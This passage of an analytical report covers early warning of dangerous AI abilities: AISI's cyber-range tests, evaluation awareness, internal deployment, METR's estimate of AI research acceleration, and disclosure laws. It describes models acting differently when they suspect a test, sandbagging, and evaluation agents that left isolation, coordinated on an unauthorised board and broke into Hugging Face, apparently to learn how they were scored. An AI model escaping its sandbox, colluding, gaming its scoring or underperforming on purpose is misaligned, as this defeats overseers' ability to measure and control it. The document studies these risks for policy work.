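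Stelling and colleagues found this kind of vagueness at all 12 companies. Each scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Several also judge risk relative to their competitors, so a company could decide that a dangerous ability matters less once a rival has released it. This doesn't help an analyst determine whether the ability exists, though it may be a sensible way to assess added harm.

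Judgment can also lead to an earlier warning. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September, so an official who acted on the first announcement could have acted 25 days earlier than one who waited for proof.

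### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. Some of its tests use cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

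AISI gives the agent access to the network, tells it to attack, and lets it use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, that many tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. The score is the average number of steps completed over several runs, usually ten. The network has no live defenders, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

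AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version finished it in six of ten attempts and also got through Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten.

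AISI then built harder ranges, and published the results for the hardest, Zero Energy, on 1 December. This range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers planted a route in the earlier range but none in Zero Energy, so the models had to find a way in that the designers didn't know about.

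*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent must gain administrative control of a network's research section without being told how. The agent starts on a separate machine with a connection to the network but no passwords for it. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators, and software that automatically blocks suspicious activity. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

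| Model | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average, never finished | no published result |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 steps on average, finished 3 of 10 runs | no published result |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | finished 6 of 10 runs | no published result |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | nearly all steps | failed every run |
| GPT-6 Astra | no published result | solved every completed run |
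| GPT-6.2 Astra | no published result | solved all 12 runs |

The last figure comes from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Reports on another model, GPT-5.5, differ slightly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, while the article on the newer Mythos version gives three.

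GPT-5.6 Sol could nearly complete the easier range, The Last Ones, but made no progress on the harder one, Zero Energy, which its successor then solved every time. An analyst watching only Zero Energy would have seen no progress until the successor solved it. The step count on The Last Ones gave earlier warning, because it had reached 16 of 32 before any model could finish the range. Partial credit is therefore very useful in a warning test, even though a pass-or-fail result is clearer.

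Zero Energy is close to the kind of task-specific test that could define a threshold, but it differs from a real military target. It had no security team, human or AI, to respond to alerts. AISI had also switched off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outer machines, so the test didn't fully cover breaking in from outside.

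These are serious gaps, though some of them exist in real networks too, since many organisations are late with updates and have mistakes in their router settings. The missing security team matters most. Without one, the result is strong evidence that a model can defeat good automatic defences, but much weaker evidence that it can defeat a good security team.

### How much notice the tests give

Governments learn of such results before the public does if developers give them access to their models. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models before and after release and works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

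The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The department gave the centre its present name in June 2025 and put it in charge of unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. In August 2024, the centre's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. These agreements are voluntary, so the length of the head start depends largely on when the developer hands over the model. Together with AISI, the predecessor tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and the results became public about four weeks after the release.

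OpenAI promised on 7 August to work with government agencies on testing GPT-6 Astra, and it still had not released the model on 1 September. An agency that got access promptly would have had several weeks with the model before its release. If a developer shares a model early and then holds it back to build safeguards, an agency could have months. The public learned about Zero Energy on 1 December, by which time Astra had been in use since at least October.

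Developers sometimes warn the public that a threshold may be near. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High two months later, in February. But such warnings are voluntary, so outsiders can't rely on getting them.

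A model that passes a test already has the ability, so the lead time for that model is zero or less, even if the test comes before release. The only time left is the time until someone uses the ability. To get warning of the ability itself, an analyst has to look at how earlier models did on easier tests. For example, on 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to take over AISI's weakly defended network. Four months later, on 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. A government that started preparing in April and needed seven months, as in the earlier example, would have finished in November, three months after OpenAI's statement.

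The weeks before a release leave time only for smaller steps, such as restricting who gets access to the model.

### When a low score is false comfort

Testers can miss some of a model's ability if their elicitation, meaning the tools, prompting and effort they use to bring out what it can do, is too weak. In the tests of Mythos Preview, AISI found that performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have produced more successes. AISI also thinks better tools or a human guide could improve the Zero Energy results. This matters a good deal for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose failures may partly reflect the set-up, but little for a model that succeeded every time.

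The same model can get very different results in different tests. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27 percent on one of OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered it in live contests against human teams, and it came 25th out of 368 in one of the year's hardest. They pasted some of the problems into ChatGPT by hand and showed it the error message when an answer failed. The exercise and the contest had different problems, so the gap doesn't measure the value of that help. Still, an official who had seen only the 27 percent would have badly underestimated what a person could do with GPT-5.

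Reassuring results also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 Reworr and colleagues wrote that AI could not yet conduct full cyber operations without human guidance. Five months later Mythos Preview did so in a simulated network.

A model can also score low on a test because it refuses to take part. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. That is the right choice for military warning, because a state that steals a model can train it not to refuse, and the developer's own government might get a version without the safeguards.

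A harder problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic, based on the model's internal activity, that counts only cases where the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. These made up 43 percent of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the behaviour changed.

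A model that suspects it is being tested may choose to act differently. This is a serious problem for alignment evaluations, which measure what a model chooses to do, but it matters less for capability tests. In Zero Energy, the model has instructions to break into a network, and knowing that the network is simulated doesn't give it skills it lacks, so a success is still good evidence of capability.

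Failing a test is weaker evidence than passing one, because a model that recognises a test might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The testing organisation Apollo Research demonstrated this in 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on arithmetic questions after reading a document suggesting that it would lose its arithmetic ability if it scored well. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, but it acknowledges that it may have underestimated their abilities.

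Failing easy tasks while passing hard ones is only weak evidence that a model is deliberately underperforming. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 14 percent of the challenges labelled Easy, 15 percent of the Medium ones and 17 percent of the Hard ones. Deliberate failure could produce this pattern, but so could labels that match what is hard for people better than what is hard for models. A more convincing check is to train the model briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score rises by more than so little practice could explain.

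### When a high score is a false alarm

A model may do well on a test because it has already seen the answers. ExploitBench, on which Astra scored 100 percent, uses flaws that were already public, so descriptions of them could have been in the training data. OpenAI worried about this contamination and built a new test from 20 serious flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The second test supported the warning from the first, but an analyst could not have ruled out contamination from the 100 percent score alone.

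Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. Once several models can nearly complete The Last Ones, another high score on it provides almost no new evidence, though it may still make headlines. AISI predicted in April that ranges without defences would soon be unable to distinguish the best models from one another.

Weak targets can make an ability look more general than it is. After the April test, AISI said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. An official who concluded from that result that military networks were open to attack would have gone well beyond the evidence. By December that conclusion was much easier to defend because Zero Energy had stronger controls, though the lack of a security team still left room for doubt.

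Finding a flaw is also only the first step of an attack, so reports that an AI has found thousands of them can be misleading. Many flaws only crash a program. In a hardened system, a useful flaw often gets the attacker past just one layer of protection, so the attacker has to combine several. Astra had to do this to get from a web page to running commands on the computer behind the browser. A real attacker would then still have to move through the network unnoticed.

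Irregular's results suggest that GPT-6 Astra could not yet reach the top of this range. It solved 63 percent of the Easy challenges and 39 percent of the Hard ones, far more than its predecessor, but none of the Elite ones. OpenAI had by then placed the model at its highest level of danger. The two assessments are compatible because OpenAI's definition of that level does not require success against every target.

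Records of real attacks are a poor check on test results. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that by November the NCSC had seen a marked rise in attacks that used AI. None of them exploited a new kind of weakness, and many of the attackers were using cheap open models. These attacks therefore provide little evidence of what the strongest models can do, and a month with few attacks doesn't show that a test result was wrong. An intelligence service that had found a new way into a rival's network would also have good reason to keep it secret.

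### Break-ins and records outside the tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

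Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the incident as an AI model finding new flaws, escaping from its test environment and completing an intrusion into a working company's network. The consultancy sells cyber services, so it has an interest in making the incident sound dramatic. But the incident does provide some of the evidence that the simulations don't, because nobody had built or simplified the target for the agents. It also showed that large numbers of agents could cooperate on an attack without being told to.

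The Hugging Face break-in is weaker evidence in other ways. The target was not a military network, and a single break-in gives no success rate, even though it involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the break-in. That is reassuring about customers, but a state with an unrestricted copy would not face those safeguards.

Other incidents showed less ability. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, and Martin reports that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The number of such incidents depends heavily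 on how carefully people build the tests, so an analyst should pay more attention to what the model managed to do after it reached real systems.

Developers can also take a long time to notice a possible warning. One of Anthropic's four cases dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and staff found it only in August, seven months later.

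The factoring records of September 2026 were public from the start. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors, and researchers measure progress in factoring with a published list of challenge numbers. The record had been 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with its Devin agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. Nobody can fake such a result, because anyone can multiply the two factors and compare the product with the challenge number.

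It would be easy to read the records as a sign that AI is about to break military encryption. The agents had adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, and then used idle machines for the calculation. They did not need a new mathematical method. The running time of the number field sieve, the method behind earlier records, grows roughly as

$$\exp\left(1.92\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln \ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

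where *N* is the number to factor. By this estimate, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, which fits Weis's statement that many organisations with large numbers of graphics chips could now break 1024-bit keys. A 2048-bit number, the usual minimum today, takes more than ten billion times as much. Old equipment that still uses short keys is in danger, but faster software alone won't close the rest of the gap.

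The records are better evidence for the threshold of expert labour in bulk. Adapting this software is specialised work, and two people at different companies each got an AI agent to do it well enough to beat a record that had stood for six years. This may be partly because few others had been trying, since a bigger factoring record brings little reward for a lot of computing time. That makes the result less impressive as codebreaking, but cheap expert labour would also first show up in jobs like this, which specialists could have done but had not found worth their time.

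## What can be learned from models that developers use but have not released?

Outsiders judge AI progress mainly by the models they can use, but the strongest model may already be in use inside the company that built it. Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model it has not released. Employees may have the model write code, run experiments or look for security flaws. A model that can break into guarded networks can do so before its release, and a spy could steal a copy before then too. METR argued in a January 2025 post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that testing models before release is not an adequate way to manage their risks.

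### How far ahead the internal models are

Companies rarely announce when they start using a model internally, so an analyst has to estimate how long they used it before releasing it from dates that come out later.

| Model | Earliest dated sign of it | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | OpenAI showed its results on 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | nearly four months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | an early version reached real systems during a security test in January 2026 | February 2026 | a few weeks |
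| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI was running training experiments by 20 July 2026 | after 1 September 2026 | at least six weeks |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Anthropic's risk report for the period to 15 July 2026 | none planned | open-ended |

The true gaps are probably longer, since someone likely used each model before the first dated evidence of it. Anthropic also used Claude Mythos Preview internally before announcing it in April.

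The dates for Astra come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on 6 September 2026. Between 20 July and 6 August, OpenAI used most of the computing power for Astra training experiments to test new safety and security measures. On 7 August, it warned about Astra's hacking abilities and restricted the model to more secure research environments. Computing power for Astra fell by a further 59 percent in the following week, but work on other models expanded to use about 85 percent of what Astra had lost. A restriction on one model is therefore poor evidence that a company's research has slowed.

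Model 2 is harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed the model on 14 August and has no plans to release it. A company may withhold a model because it is dangerous, because it costs too much to run, or because it was only an experiment. So the existence of an unreleased model is weak evidence that a threshold is near unless someone also reveals what the model can do.

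When progress is faster, the same lead in months means a larger difference in ability between internal and public models. Suppose the best internal model is three months ahead of the best public one. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the internal model can finish tasks about 1.8 times as long as the public one can. If they double every 1.8 months, it can finish tasks about 3.2 times as long.

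Leaving out internal models can also hide a change in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Including the company's internal models makes that argument much harder to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times the old pace to about 1.9 times.

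### Results that reveal an unreleased model

Sometimes a company reveals an internal model by publishing its work. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody can fake such a proof, but it doesn't show how much people helped or how much computing time the model used.

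Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. Anthropic published the algorithm before the end of the month. It refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Outsiders therefore learned of this ability within about two weeks, much sooner than if they had waited for the model's release.

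These results show mathematical ability, which is only indirect evidence of military ability. They are most relevant to weapons design, which involves hard mathematics, and least relevant to moving through a guarded network unnoticed. The 3-SAT result concerns how running time grows as problems become very large. One can restate the search for a cipher's key as a 3-SAT problem, but an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly can still be useless on a real cipher, so the result does not mean the end of encryption.

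An official who sees such a result should ask the company, or a government tester with access, how the same model does on cyber ranges. A month without such results should not reassure the official, since companies choose which results to publish and have little reason to publicize a new way to break into computers.

### Why faster research shortens every warning

AI R&D acceleration is how much AI speeds up the development of new AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible end point where agents build and train models themselves and each version of Claude improves the next. Acceleration can begin long before that, while people still choose the projects and AI does a growing share of the work.

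A speedup in research is useful as a leading indicator because it affects how much warning the other signals give. An analyst estimates a signal's lead time from past experience, such as the months between partial success on one cyber range and full success on a harder one. If research then speeds up, the next interval will be shorter. In the earlier example, the government had nine months of lead time and needed seven. If research runs at twice the pace, the lead time shrinks to four and a half months, and the government finishes two and a half months late unless it speeds up its own work. AI may help it write software repairs faster, but probably won't much shorten the time it takes to agree on a budget.

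The projections of task length would change too. The projected date of April 2027 for a working month depends on a growth rate estimated mostly from data before the end of 2025. If horizons have since grown twice as fast, the working month would have arrived in about September 2026. Nobody has shown that horizons sped up by that much, but an analyst who knows that research has accelerated should give more weight to the early dates.

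The effect may also reinforce itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop with three links: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. The second link is the most likely to slow this loop, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and extra labour is of little use without enough chips for the experiments. Davidson thinks recent progress rules out the strongest versions of this objection, since research has roughly doubled in speed without reaching the limit, but that a shortage of chips could still matter later.

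### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

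METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report some disagreement within METR's team.

The public part of the case depends on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before:

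| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The main interval makes it unlikely that chance alone produced the speed-up. But the 1.1 in the second row is hardly a speed-up, so the result depends a good deal on the analysts' choices. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's older scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the other companies' scores may be misleading.

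METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, but thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, are an obvious candidate. Epoch AI found that they improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new training method can therefore speed up progress even if people do all the research.

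AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", and METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny says METR saw evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore have METR's conclusion and only the weaker part of its argument, and must trust its judgment for the rest.

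METR disclosed several facts that bear on that trust. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. None of this is a strong reason to think the estimate is wrong. A government with legal powers would still do better to ask for the unredacted version than to debate the public one.

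Access changed some people's minds. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more. An official who relied on outside experts would have expected a smaller speed-up than the company had already published.

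### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it has probably sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material.)

A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. Call them *c* for compute and *a* for algorithms. If total growth doubles while compute grows no faster than before, the whole increase has to come from algorithms, and their new growth rate *a′* must satisfy

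$$\frac{a'}{a} = 2 + \frac{c}{a}$$

Algorithms must now improve three times as fast as before if they used to contribute as much as compute, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to contribute twice as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

Researchers also need compute for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labour. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the labour needed rises the longer the fast pace lasts. Cotra estimates that it takes about ten times the labour, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

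The agreement between ten and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ten depends on the assumption that METR's doubling is right and on a guess about how much experiments matter, and self-reports have a poor record. But even four would be important for expert labour in bulk, because it would mean that in at least one demanding technical field, AI already does work that would otherwise take several times as many specialists. AI companies are unusually well placed to benefit in this way, because their staff know the tools and can reorganise their work around them.

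### What Anthropic said about its own pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for progress sped up by AI. By Cotra's account, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference. Anthropic's public statements about the threshold lagged behind its private beliefs.

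In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes clear that the conclusion did not cover Mythos Preview, a stronger model and the best the company had.

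Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products, and that research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. A commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company still called the risk "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests could no longer measure further improvement.

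METR had also read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was that progress had become just under two times as fast. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

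Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its two reports on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models.

If METR is right about July, the public learned of the crossing almost four months late, which is more than half of the seven months the government in the earlier example needs to respond. Companies also have reasons to overstate or understate their progress in such statements. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to report fast progress, but a higher figure also makes regulation more likely and commits the company to more precautions.

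The threshold's wording has an advantage, though, because it lets a company act on what it expects and so give notice before the event. Such notice is more useful to a warning analyst than a confirmed measurement that comes three months later.

### OpenAI's record of finished tasks

OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents finish the work its researchers give them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), the company estimates that in October agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring a training run but failed at 75 percent of jobs writing the code that serves models to users.

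By this measure, OpenAI's agents have a 50 percent horizon of roughly two to four hours on the company's own research. That is far below what METR's chart would suggest for models this strong, but the measure may understate the agents' progress. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents and tend to choose harder ones as the agents improve, which holds down the success rate. The September report also notes that an AI classifier judged which attempts succeeded, and that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

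Use of these models has grown faster than their success. In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work, whereas before June total agent time had been less than total human working time. The median researcher's daily use of AI rose from about $600 at list prices in August to $2,400 in the November report. Such figures are hard to fake in a company's accounts, but they measure the resources put into research rather than its results. A team could spend four times as much on agents because they have become four times as useful, or because it has stopped checking whether they are worth the money.

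Other details are more convincing because nobody set out to measure productivity with them. Several OpenAI teams used to hold sessions to help researchers with broken experiments, and attendance fell so far that one team stopped holding them. Posts in an internal support channel also declined. But high-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents did, so people were still deciding what to work on.

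### How the figures mislead

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a METR experiment described in a talk published by AI Engineer, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it, even though they had expected to be faster. This is a good reason to distrust a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Mythos had made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a third party should run such surveys, and that Anthropic should say what its leaders themselves believe.

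But that experiment is old by the standards of the field, and newer ones tend to underestimate how much AI speeds up developers. In a follow-up that METR (2026) reported in February 2026, developers held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most, and the keenest users of AI were probably missing. METR concluded that its estimate of the speed-up was likely too low. Since surveys tend to overestimate the speed-up, the true figure lies somewhere in the wide range between the survey and experimental estimates.

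Counting code can also overstate how much faster research is going. After Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code, METR (2026) worked out what this could mean for research output. If coding took half of a researcher's time, and coding and other work can partly substitute for each other, output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. If every unit of research needs a fixed amount of both, faster coding can at most double output, because the other work still takes as long as before. Both figures may be too high, because they assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI tends to write long programs, and a team that tests eight times as many ideas may find that most of the extra ones were not worth testing.

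Inferring military ability from faster research is harder still. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, whose answers a program or a model can grade. A company may use its extra research to make models cheaper or improve customer service. Doubled speed also doesn't show how much progress remains, so the same acceleration could appear three months or three years before a threshold.

Faster AI research is only modest evidence that a particular threshold is near, and it is stronger evidence for some thresholds than for others. Network intrusion relies on the coding skills that developers are working hardest to improve, so faster research is likely to bring that threshold closer even if nobody intends it. The evidence is weaker for weapons design, where physical testing still takes time.

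### Who has to be told

Three sets of rules require developers to tell a government something about their strongest models, or soon will:

| Rules | In force | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | yes | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

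SB 53 deals with internal use most directly. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations (METR, 2026), and it puts stricter duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must send a state agency at least a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they propose (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

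This arrangement has several gaps for a government that wants early warning. The summaries are three months apart, which is a long time when the length of tasks that models can finish doubles in 3.6 months. A model that becomes dangerous the day after one summary may not appear until the next. The company decides what to assess and how, and the legislature dropped a plan for independent audits, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The Future of Privacy Forum notes in *California's SB 53* that the law concentrates on duties at the time of release and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The summaries go to California's emergency services office, which has no particular expertise in military subjects such as submarine warfare.

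The deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter, but they start only when something has gone wrong. A model that is under full control in a company's own laboratory has not caused an incident by gaining the ability to take over a guarded network.

New York's law will be quicker and will require more detailed safety frameworks, but METR considers it otherwise quite similar to California's. In Europe, developers that sign the Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, agree to evaluate their models and report serious incidents to regulators. But European law mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, so it is much less certain to apply to a model that an American company uses only internally.

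None of these rules makes a company report how much AI is speeding up its research. In September, OpenAI wrote that it and its competitors should have to track this publicly, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Chan and Huamani write that the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. Publishing the details may not be the best remedy, since they could help rivals catch up. A company could instead give them to a few officials with security clearances, who would then have the half of METR's argument that the public lacks.

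### What employees can report

Employees see an internal model months before anyone else, and they can reveal what a company has left out of its official summaries. California protects employees who report certain risks or violations of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds similar protection in most of the rules it compares, but not in New York's.

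California's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who uses the model every day but has no such duties may fall outside it. It is also better suited to reporting a danger or a breach of the rules than to reporting what a model can do.

A warning from an employee also has the weaknesses of the surveys. A person who works with a new model every day may overrate it, and few AI researchers know what a navy or a signals intelligence agency would find useful. An official who receives a warning should treat it as a reason to request a test, which a government institute could run within weeks if the company cooperates. If the company refuses, the official still knows that the model exists and which ability to ask about.

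## How much warning do computing power and investment give?

Computing power and investment give outsiders earlier notice than test results or employees' reports, which can come only after a model has been trained. Before training, a company needs chips, a building to put them in and enough electricity to run them, and getting all three usually takes years. A large data centre is also hard to hide. These signs give the least information, however, because a data centre shows that somebody could train a large model but not what the model could do.

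### From chip order to finished model

The stages overlap, since companies order chips while they are still building, but each has a rough length:

| Stage | Typical time | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia orders parts for future chips | perhaps 1.5 to 3 years before sale | supply commitments in company filings |
| Building a site, from land clearing to a gigawatt of power | about 2 years | satellite images; building, air and water permits |
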